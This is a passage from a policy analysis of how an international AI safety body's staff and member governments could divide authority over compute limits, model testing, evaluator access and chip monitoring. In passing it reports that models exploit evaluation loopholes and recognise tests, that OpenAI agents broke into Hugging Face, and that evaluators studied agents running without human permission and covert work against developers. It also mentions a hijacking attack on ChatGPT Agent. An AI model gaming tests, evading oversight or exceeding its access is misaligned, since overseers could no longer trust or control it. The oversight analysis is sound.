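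Uncertainty about an expert's bias can even make some advice more credible. Blume and colleagues mention a model by Morgan and Stocken in which experts who share the leader's aims can report low values exactly. Leaders who suspect the staff of leaning towards strictness have little reason to doubt a report that a model is fairly safe.

The assumption that the staff know the truth is also optimistic, particularly if developers limit what staff can observe. Leaders should compare the staff's bias with how much more the staff know than leaders do, rather than with leaders' total uncertainty. If tests removed only half of the uncertainty, measured as variance, free delegation would beat deciding blind only up to a bias of about 0.20, instead of 0.29. Delegating to staff who knew no more than ministers would add the staff's bias without reducing uncertainty.

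Leaders must also be able to commit to not interfering. When the staff choose 0.60 with a known bias of 0.2, leaders can work out that θ is 0.40 and would like to correct the standard. If the staff expect a correction, they will exaggerate, and their choice will serve only as advice. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) showed that leaders who deal with a succession of experts can keep their promises because breaking one would damage later cooperation. This works best for patient leaders. A president who faces an election next year may care more about a delayed product than about whether the staff will be candid with the next president.

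A charter can provide some of the missing commitment to staff decisions by requiring a council majority to overturn them, so that no government can do so alone.

Bias also means something different when there are many leaders. Suppose one government wants a standard 0.2 looser than the staff do and another wants one 0.2 stricter. If the staff decide, each government loses 0.04, for a total of 0.08. If either government decides, it loses nothing but the other loses 0.16, which is twice that total. Neutral staff could therefore be an acceptable compromise even if nobody fully agreed with them.

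Governments still have to learn what the staff know, and they may use the information against each other. In the model in *A Servant of Two Masters* (Johns 2007), an international official sends public messages to two policymakers, who then bargain over a policy. The way they bargain strongly affects how honestly the official reports and what kind of official they should appoint. The table's ranking of advice and delegation may therefore not hold for a divided council.

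### What happens when members can leave

Unlike a national parliament that delegates to a domestic agency, a government can leave an international organisation when it dislikes a decision. *Sovereignty and Delegation in International Organizations* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 2007) models this by assuming that each member benefits more when others join. The organisation chooses a policy, and every country then decides whether to be a member. Discretion depends on the "biggest weakest link", the least willing of the countries whose departure would make the organisation collapse.

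In an AI body, the country whose threat to leave mattered most would probably be the United States or China. Suppose governments agree on the best cap, 0.95, but that country would leave if the standard rose above 0.60. Staff who wanted to keep the country in the body would never set the standard higher than that. With a staff bias of 0.05, the average loss to the other governments would be about 0.023, ten times the loss under the 0.95 cap. Nearly all of the loss would come from cases where the AI models were dangerous and the standard was too loose. A council vote would not solve this, because the same country could leave after losing the vote.

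Epstein and O'Halloran illustrate the model with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. In 1980 it published a report that the United States and Britain condemned as an attack on press freedom. The United States left in 1984, Britain in 1985 and Singapore in 1986. UNESCO later toned down its rhetoric and reorganised, and Britain returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003. These events fit the model, but Epstein and O'Halloran point out that changes in the members' own preferences could also explain them.

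Their model also predicts that organisations have more discretion when their members want similar things. A coalition of the states that signed the September call could probably give its staff wider limits than a body that included the United States and China, but it would govern far fewer of the developers that matter.

Other research makes large biases look less likely. Ege (2020), in *What international bureaucrats really want*, reviewed 39 journal articles and found that most portray international officials as responsible and less self-centred than economic theories of bureaucracy predict. But conscientious officials can still be biased in the model's sense if they sincerely want more caution than governments do. Christensen and Yesilkagit, in *International public administrations*, criticise this literature for poorly developed concepts, so it is little help in estimating b.

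There are also few cases of strong delegation to learn from. Guzman and Landsidle argue in *The Myth of International Delegation* that countries have not handed international institutions powers that seriously threaten their sovereignty. If they are right, governments have mostly declined to delegate as the simple model recommends. Governments may be undervaluing expertise, but they may also have good reasons that the model omits, such as having to answer to voters for decisions they did not make.

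The founding of UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV/AIDS, is harder to reconcile with the theory. Governments gave wide discretion to international officials who had threatened to undermine any new organisation, although the model implies that greater disagreement should lead to tighter limits. This may be because governments do not write the limits alone. International officials have helped create about two-thirds of today's intergovernmental organisations, and UN officials would probably help draft an AI body's charter too.

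## How the pace of AI progress changes the division

In the economists' models, the right standard stays the same while leaders and staff work out who should set it, but in AI it changes. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models every year.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a developer who obeys a limit of L can train a model that would have needed

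L × g^t

when the limit was new. If g is 3, a limit of 10^24 FLOP left alone for two years permits what would originally have taken 9 × 10^24. The table shows how many times looser a limit becomes. Three months is the shortest wait for a new EU threshold, and two years and eight months is the usual aviation timetable.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | 30 days | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years 8 months |
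|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.3 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 6 | 1.16 | 1.6 | 6 | 36 | 119 |
| 16 | 1.26 | 2.0 | 16 | 256 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 60 | 3,600 | 55,000 |

Even at the highest estimate, a limit drifts little in thirty days, so a council can take a month to review a staff decision without losing much. Steady progress is therefore a good reason to change limits often but a weak reason for emergency powers. Sudden jumps are a stronger reason for such powers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. If developers adopted a similar discovery, the limit would immediately be about seven times too loose.

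### Estimates of g

The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The estimate also leaves out the refinement of models after the first stage of training, which has recently produced much of developers' progress.

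*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate of g, about 6. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It then estimates how much capability extra compute adds, using three families of Llama models whose members share a training recipe but differ in compute, and attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. The result depends heavily on the family, since two imply a g of 4 or 5 and the third a g of 20. The full range runs from 1 to 50.

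The highest figures come from Aaron Scher, first author on the coalition draft, which relied on a g of 3 in November 2025. A month later, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he drew a line for each of a series of capability levels through the models that had each reached it with less compute than any before. The weighted average of the slopes implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 60 a year, and the median implied a factor of 16. He expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

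A commenter on Scher's post objected that the method seemed unreliable because its results for individual capability levels ranged from about 1 to more than 19,000. Scher reran the analysis without two suspect models and still got 44 and 16. The commenter accepted that 3 was too low for the kind of progress Scher had measured.

Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly developers match a capability that someone has already reached. They can do this partly by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. If a limit stopped everyone from training the large model, there would be nothing to distil, so the catch-up figures probably overstate how fast a strictly enforced ban would become less effective. The figures apply better where large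 models remain legal under safeguards and anyone below the limit can copy them.

The staff could reduce this problem by counting the large model's compute towards the small one's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends updating the rules for counting compute as regularly as the thresholds. Governments should treat such a rule as a substantive change, because in a case like DistilBERT's it would multiply a model's official FLOP by more than thirty.

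A limit on training compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If better methods help mainly in larger training runs, developers who cannot scale up will gain less from them. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found such methods because companies kept building larger models. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that suit small runs instead.

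Companies also differ widely from the average. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared improvements raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5 over its whole sample, while developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed for the same capability. At a g of 6, a factor of 61 is more than two years of progress. A FLOP limit that is harmless for one company could therefore be far too loose for another on the day it takes effect.

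Epoch AI's post gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Drafters could reasonably plan for g between 6 and 20, as long as every part of the charter would still work if the true value were well outside that range.

### Longer tasks and worn-out tests

Ministers might find the drift easier to judge by what models can do. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Ho and colleagues found that this length closely follows their own capability scale and that recent progress corresponds to a doubling every four to five months. If the length doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Their simple extrapolation reaches tasks of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. On the aviation timetable, a standard that the staff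 proposed in December 2026 would not yet apply in October 2028.

A fixed compute limit would slow this growth without stopping it. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. Each additional point corresponds to handling tasks about 40 times as long. A developer who never used more compute could therefore expect its models to handle tasks about nine times as long after two years, although the estimates are consistent with anything from 2 to 40 times.

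Task length has weaknesses as a measure. A model that succeeds half the time is not dependable, and one that can program for a whole day may not help anyone make a pathogen. METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours, so nobody can be sure that the doubling time is still four months for the most capable models.

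Benchmarks also become outdated, usually within months or a few years. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was among the toughest tests that Ho and colleagues rated in 2025. At its launch that July, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the correction, which dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

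Saturation does less harm to a safety threshold than to a ranking. If every new model completed ten simulated network attacks out of ten, the staff would still know that each had exceeded the cut-off of five, but not by how much. They would need to know that before setting a second, stricter threshold. A test can also become unreliable while scores stay low. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

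### Speed helps the staff's case and hurts it

The case for letting staff decide gets stronger as votes fall further behind AI progress. If g is 6 and a proposal takes two years to come into force, the limit will be 36 times looser than the staff intended when it takes effect. They could allow for the delay by proposing a limit 36 times stricter than the one they want today, but governments that already suspect them of exaggerating could not easily tell this allowance from bias. Leaders can act quickly when they choose to, as the US order of June 2026 showed, but a council would have to do so repeatedly, perhaps several times a year.

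Fast progress also makes the staff less reliable. Much of the argument for delegation rests on how much more they know than ministers, and that advantage shrinks when their tests stop distinguishing between models. The staff could easily misread a change of pace. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a statistical method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when the speed had not changed. In real data, progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 from April 2024, just below the factor of 2 that the method required for a detection.

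These results suggest that a thirty-day emergency period is too short for responding to a suspected acceleration, because staff would have to ask governments to keep the change before the data could confirm the acceleration. Thirty days is more suitable when the staff have found a specific new method and can demonstrate it in an experiment. A false alarm could also make a developer lose a month of training.

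The staff can err by making standards too strict or too loose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that controls can become too strict, for instance when a controlled item becomes freely available, and recommends a review at least every year. Heim and Koessler add in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a threshold may need to move up or down as knowledge of the risks improves and society adapts.

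Even the direction of routine changes depends on what governments want the threshold to do. It has to fall by a factor of g each year to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, but rise as training runs grow to cover only the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read the EU's AI Act in the second way, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in computing hardware at 3.75 times a year, combining 1.5 times from better chips and 2.5 times from higher spending. If training runs grow at that rate and g is 6, the two policies would produce thresholds about 500 times apart after two years. The staff should not choose between them as part of a technical update.

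### Limits that fall by formula

Governments could fix the purpose in advance and vote for a limit that falls automatically. If the charter reduces it by a factor r each year, the limit after t years is L / r^t, and the drift that remains is

(g / r)^t

If g is 6, a formula with r set at 3, which lowers the limit threefold a year, would reduce two years of drift from a factor of 36 to a factor of 4. If r were set at 60, the limit would be 100 times too strict after two years. A cautious formula therefore removes much of the problem without much risk of overshooting. Even if g were only 1.5, setting r at 3 would make the limit four times too strict after two years, which governments could correct.

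Developers would probably prefer a formula to sudden changes by the staff, because they could see years ahead when a planned run would become illegal. But a formula can't account in advance for another advance like the transformer, so the staff would still need authority to tighten the limit faster than scheduled when they had evidence of a jump, and governments would still need to review r. Choosing r partly means choosing which error to risk, so the staff should publish their estimate of g with its range and let the political organ adopt a value for r.

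Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the coalition draft's limit of 16 H100 chips for unmonitored clusters would have to fall by a factor of three each year to maintain the same protection. At that rate it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years, or in one year if g were 16. The limit cannot keep falling forever, because inspectors have to be able to find the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that computing power per dollar also grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so more and more people could afford the runs that escape monitoring.

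### Expiry dates and capability thresholds

An expiry date would force governments to reconsider a limit, but who gains if they can't agree would still depend on what happens to the limit by default. Countries that wanted looser rules would gain if it lapsed, and countries that wanted strict rules would gain if a much stricter limit replaced it. Keeping the old limit in force, still set by its formula, would favour neither side as much.

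Tests should expire when set conditions are met, because nobody knows in advance when they will stop being useful. The charter could retire a test when, for example, three models from different developers had succeeded on every attempt, or when the staff found evidence that models recognised it. The staff should then be free to replace it without a vote. To keep the level of risk the same, they would have to run both tests on the same models for a while and set the new test's cut-off so that the results matched. They could not do this if the treaty itself named the test.

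Capability thresholds avoid the drift in g. A model that completes six in ten network attacks crosses the threshold whether its developer used 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP to train it. But a developer has to train the model before anyone can test it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), nobody yet knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model, and a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. A test after training may therefore come too late for the most dangerous capabilities.

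Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny and capability tests to decide what safeguards they need. Errors in the compute threshold then do less damage, as with the EU's threshold. But a model below the threshold may not be tested at all, so the threshold still has to fall as methods improve. Governments could give the staff wide freedom to lower a threshold that only triggers tests, because a mistake would take up some of a developer's time with testing. They have much more reason to keep control of a threshold that bans a model.

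### Restrictions on algorithm research

The coalition draft goes further and would ban some research into more capable general models in order to lower g itself. Governments would verify the ban through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Barnett likewise thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

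If the ban worked, it would do more than any other remedy to make slow political decisions safe. If it reduced g to 1.2, a limit would loosen by only 44% in two years. But Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. States that refuse to let inspectors into military data centres may also refuse to let them see secret research. Barnett points out that interviewing scientists would achieve little once AI systems could do the research.

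Better data may also defeat the ban on new algorithms. Epoch AI's post argues that much of the progress attributed to algorithms comes from training text that is cleaner, more carefully chosen or artificially generated. Companies produce such data for ordinary commercial reasons, and the ban might not affect most of this work. Extending the ban to data would affect a much larger industry.

Both draft treaties let the Director-General move the boundary of banned research for thirty days without a vote. Moving it changes what people may study and publish, and an interrupted project may never resume. A charter would do better to have governments set the boundary and let staff judge whether a particular project falls inside it, with a right of appeal.

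### How slow progress would have to be

Whether governments can take two years over a new limit depends on how much drift they will accept. If they accept a factor of D, g must be no higher than the square root of D. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set thresholds with a roughly tenfold safety buffer, to allow for improvements made after the first stage of training. If the same buffer had to cover all progress, governments could take two years if g were no higher than about 3.2, but could follow the full aviation timetable only if g were below 2.4.

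A tenfold buffer would last about 15 months at a g of 6, ten months at 16 and less than seven at 60. But a limit that starts ten times too strict blocks or burdens many harmless models, and governments would have to decide whether the extra time to deliberate justified that.

Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI systems can complete gives a similar result. A tenfold increase in two years corresponds to a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's estimate of the pace before 2024. If task length doubles every four months, the same increase takes about 13 months. A two-year cycle would have been just about fast enough in the early 2020s, but it is now too slow for numerical limits unless the staff or a formula adjusts them between votes. Governments could still take two years to decide on a duty to report incidents, or on the level of risk they accept, because neither becomes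 less strict when training gets cheaper.

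## Access to models and computing power

Staff can correct a limit between votes only if they find out that it is wrong. Suppose the staff of the invented AI body want to run the network-attack test on a new model, and the developer gives them only the version it plans to sell. That version's safeguards make it refuse, so it completes none of the ten attempts and the staff clear it. If a thief copied the model and removed the safeguards, it might complete seven. The charter gives the staff formal authority over the test, but the developer has the real authority because it chooses which version they can test.

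To do their job, the staff would need five things, most of which private companies now hold.

| What the staff need | What they would use it for | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models, with and without safeguards | Testing before sale or internal use | Developers |
| Internal test records and incident logs | Checking companies' claims, finding unreported failures | Developers |
| Compute for testing | Repeating tests and giving models enough tokens | Developers and cloud companies |
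| Knowledge of where chips are | Finding undeclared training runs | Chip makers, cloud companies, intelligence services |
| Specialists | Designing tests and interpreting results | Mostly developers, plus a few institutes and non-profits |

### What developers let outsiders see

The British and American institutes test models under voluntary agreements. Their first joint pre-release test covered an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they published the results in November 2024. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts but 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Seventeen months later, another Claude model completed all 32 steps of an attack that the British institute uses as a test.

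Early access can greatly affect what testers find. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studied OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent before its release and then attacked the released product. It found two weaknesses that at first looked useless to an attacker. The testers combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*, 2025). OpenAI had agreed to the early access and the testing voluntarily.

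Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators frequently get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

Evaluators got much more access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies could not veto the public report, but each could leave the exercise silently any time before approving the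 use of its information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Its six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters story in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information from the team's findings but cannot veto the findings, and METR may publicly object to a removal.

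Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level, at which evaluators would get more information and could publish without approval.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the evaluation.

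The restrictions are much tighter than Altman's promise of "employee-like access" suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. Assessors approached by any other employee must bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's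 pledge.

Even generous access is of limited use without enough people to analyse the material. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong. An international body with a handful of specialists would have the same problem at several companies at once.

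No global body has comparable access. The UN's scientific panel reviews existing research. The European Commission comes closest, because the AI Act allows it to request access to a general-purpose model, including the source code. However, the Commission's authority covers only the EU market.

### Trade secrets, break-ins and dependence

Companies have reason to hold back some information, because the details that explain why a model is dangerous may also be the ones a competitor would most want. Anthropic withholds its architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's team at Anthropic is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. An international body could copy this separation, but its director-general would presumably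 need to see every company's results to set a common cut-off.

Evaluators are also attractive targets for hackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and METR later found attackers systematically probing its systems. METR (2026) believes that they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions, which include allowing logins only from pre-approved devices and letting researchers read results only for models they have permission to study. An international secretariat would find it harder to protect such information, because it would recruit from rival countries whose intelligence services would want it.

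The safest solution is to test models on the developer's premises and hardware, so that nothing leaves the building. But this makes the staff more dependent on the developer. They would need its permission to install a program, and its engineers might see the test and train the next model to pass it.

Dependence on companies can affect what evaluators say even when nobody censors them. METR admitted in its spring report that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of the exercise, including the option to leave silently. It contested few of the companies' redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing the compromises. Staff with a legal right of entry would have less reason to make such compromises.

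Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them, while both AI companies choose who evaluates them. A charter could let the technical staff choose the evaluators, and could treat a model as having exceeded the threshold if its developer refuses access that the standard requires. A developer that refused would then lose sales instead of avoiding a bad result.

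### What a serious test costs

A broad set of routine tests is fairly cheap. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks. A close investigation of one model costs much more, mainly because people have to design the tests and interpret the results.

According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's team at OpenAI has six people for four months, or two person-years of work. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the labour comes to $600,000. A hundred attempts at the network attack, with 100 million tokens each, would cost another $50,000 at an average price of $5 per million tokens. Ten tests of this size, to cover other hazards and weakened safeguards, would bring the total to $1.1 million. These prices are assumptions, and a developer might charge the staff less or nothing. Forty such evaluations a year would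 cost $44 million, including $20 million for tokens.

Existing institutes differ widely in what they could afford. Britain gave AISI about £66 million for 2025–26. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Only AISI and METR have funding anywhere near the scale needed for 40 close investigations a year, and both also have to pay for research.

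A budget that is adequate now may soon be too small. Hans Gundlach and co-authors found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the cost of running benchmarks on frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models tend to generate far more text as they reason. If the cost grows by a factor c each year, a flat budget that pays for 100 tests today will pay for

100 / c^t

after t years.

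| Yearly rise in cost (c) | Tests after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time until the budget buys half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58 | 33 | 11 | 7.6 months |
| 7 | 38 | 14 | 2 | 4.3 months |
| 18 | 24 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.9 months |

With fewer attempts, the staff would make more mistakes. At the lowest growth rate, the money for 100 attempts would buy only 11 two years later. If the staff cleared any model that succeeded in five or fewer of those 11, they would clear one with a true success rate of 60% about 25% of the time, compared with 3% for 100 attempts. They would wrongly hold back a model with a true rate of 40% equally often. They could save money by giving the model fewer tokens, but then they would underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

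Keeping up would require a rapidly growing budget. The $20 million for tokens would grow in two years to $180 million at the lowest rate and about $6.5 billion at the highest. The highest rate is unlikely to last, because developers' customers would have to pay similar prices. Even so, a council that approved a fixed budget for five years could take away most of the staff's ability to test without changing their mandate.

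Some tests get cheaper, though, because the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, Gundlach and co-authors also found. Staff with a flat budget could therefore still check whether cheap models had become as capable as last year's dangerous ones. They would first lose the ability to test the newest models, about which they have the most to learn.

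### Where the chips are

The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimates that the United States had about 75% and China 15% in March 2025. Their data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. Model development is nearly as concentrated. In 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models, while the rest of the world released 13.

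Most of the sites that an international inspector would want to visit are in two countries, and either government could refuse visas or classify a data centre as a military site. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, so a foreign inspector might need a licence from the government whose companies he or she was inspecting.

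A state can weaken an inspection team without expelling it. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced nuclear inspectors. Iran's safeguards agreement allowed it to reject individual inspectors. The agency kept its legal right to inspect but lost people who knew the enrichment plants. A charter for AI could limit how many inspectors a state may reject in a year and require the state to accept a replacement with the same skills before the rejected inspector leaves.

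Control over the supply of chips and models gives the United States influence far beyond its own data centres. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and American export rules cover much of this supply chain. Washington can also restrict finished models. In June 2026, it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that the order had domestic motives and that allies' loss of the model was a side effect. An international test centre that ran on American chips and tested American models would also risk losing access.

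The United States has also organised some of its suppliers and partners into Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025. Its early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and India joined in February 2026. The members want secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and data centres, and less dependence on China. Pax Silica does not set safety standards, but countries that agree on who may buy chips could also agree to sell them only to buyers who accept inspection. This would give a technical staff considerable power over everyone except the United States, whose consent the group would need.

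States with few chips can still affect how well a safety standard works. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A standard that binds only the two largest hosts of computing power would therefore delay development for a limited time.

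### Counting chips instead of reading code

The coalition draft by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors information that no international body has today. Governments would first find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity use and whistleblowers. They would then track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some visits.

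Inspectors can calculate the most computation a training run could have used from the number of chips and how long they ran, without seeing the developer's code. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers have commonly used for training. A site with 1,000 of them therefore needs at least 11.6 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's ban begins. If inspectors know that a run used 1,000 chips for ten days in that format, they can be sure that it stayed below the limit. Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed, so inspectors would need to know the format or assume the faster one.

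An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10^22, where the draft requires approval and monitoring. A small group could therefore break the approval rule without owning enough chips to prompt an inspection. The cluster would be hard to detect through its electricity use, because the chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

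Several groups could also combine their clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in two weeks if the connections between them were fast enough. The chips would cost about $50 million. Slow connections make this harder, but researchers have already trained smaller models over the internet. Inspectors would need sales records to notice that many small purchases came from one buyer.

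When monitoring chips, the staff must also distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, which the draft permits. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training generating text as it would for a customer. The staff could use chip monitoring to find training runs and check their size, but would still have to test the models.

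Under the coalition draft, the United States and China could also verify compliance for themselves. This would protect both countries against biased or incompetent staff. But the two governments might then know more than the Director-General, who would have trouble defending a decision that both American and Chinese intelligence agencies disputed. Smaller members would depend more on the staff's findings.

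### Resources the staff could call their own

A charter could guarantee the staff a share of computing power instead of a sum of money. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) and must give the staff 1% of that amount for testing. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP for each of the model's active parameters, the internal numbers it uses for that token. With a trillion active parameters, the staff could generate about 500 billion tokens, enough for 50 tests of a hundred attempts each at 100 million tokens per attempt. A 0.1% share would be enough for five tests.

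The allotment of computing power would grow with the training runs, so the staff would not have to ask the council for more money every year. It would work best if the staff could choose when to use it and keep the contents of their tests secret. Developers are unlikely to send a frontier model to a foreign data centre, so the chips would probably have to stay on their premises or in a secure site that both sides control. Developers would also need a duty to give the staff access to the right version of the model, because the allotment would be worthless if they could refuse.

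Pooling national institutes would provide specialists faster than hiring new staff. A member could lend testers to the international body, and one institute's results could count in every country. In February 2025 the American institute authorised Scale AI, a data company, to run tests under a similar arrangement. Developers could have a model tested once and choose to share the results with institutes abroad, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive facilities and still could not meet demand. This is plausible, but Scale AI sells testing and has a financial interest in the argument.

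A pool would have the same weaknesses as its members. The British and American institutes depend on voluntary agreements, and their governments could tell them to keep a finding secret for national security reasons. If two institutes supplied most of the specialists, the international staff might have little to offer when those two disagreed. Drafters could require at least three institutes to contribute to each evaluation and let the international staff publish any disagreement.

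*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends independent organisations that would run companies' private tests and publish the measurements. Its precedent is Euro NCAP, which has rated new cars in crash tests since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings help sales. If a manufacturer is unhelpful, Euro NCAP can buy the car from a dealer, but evaluators have no such way to get an unreleased AI model.

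Governments without frontier developers could use access to their markets as leverage. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. These countries would also share test facilities and systems for reporting incidents, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). LaForge and Orr want a common agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

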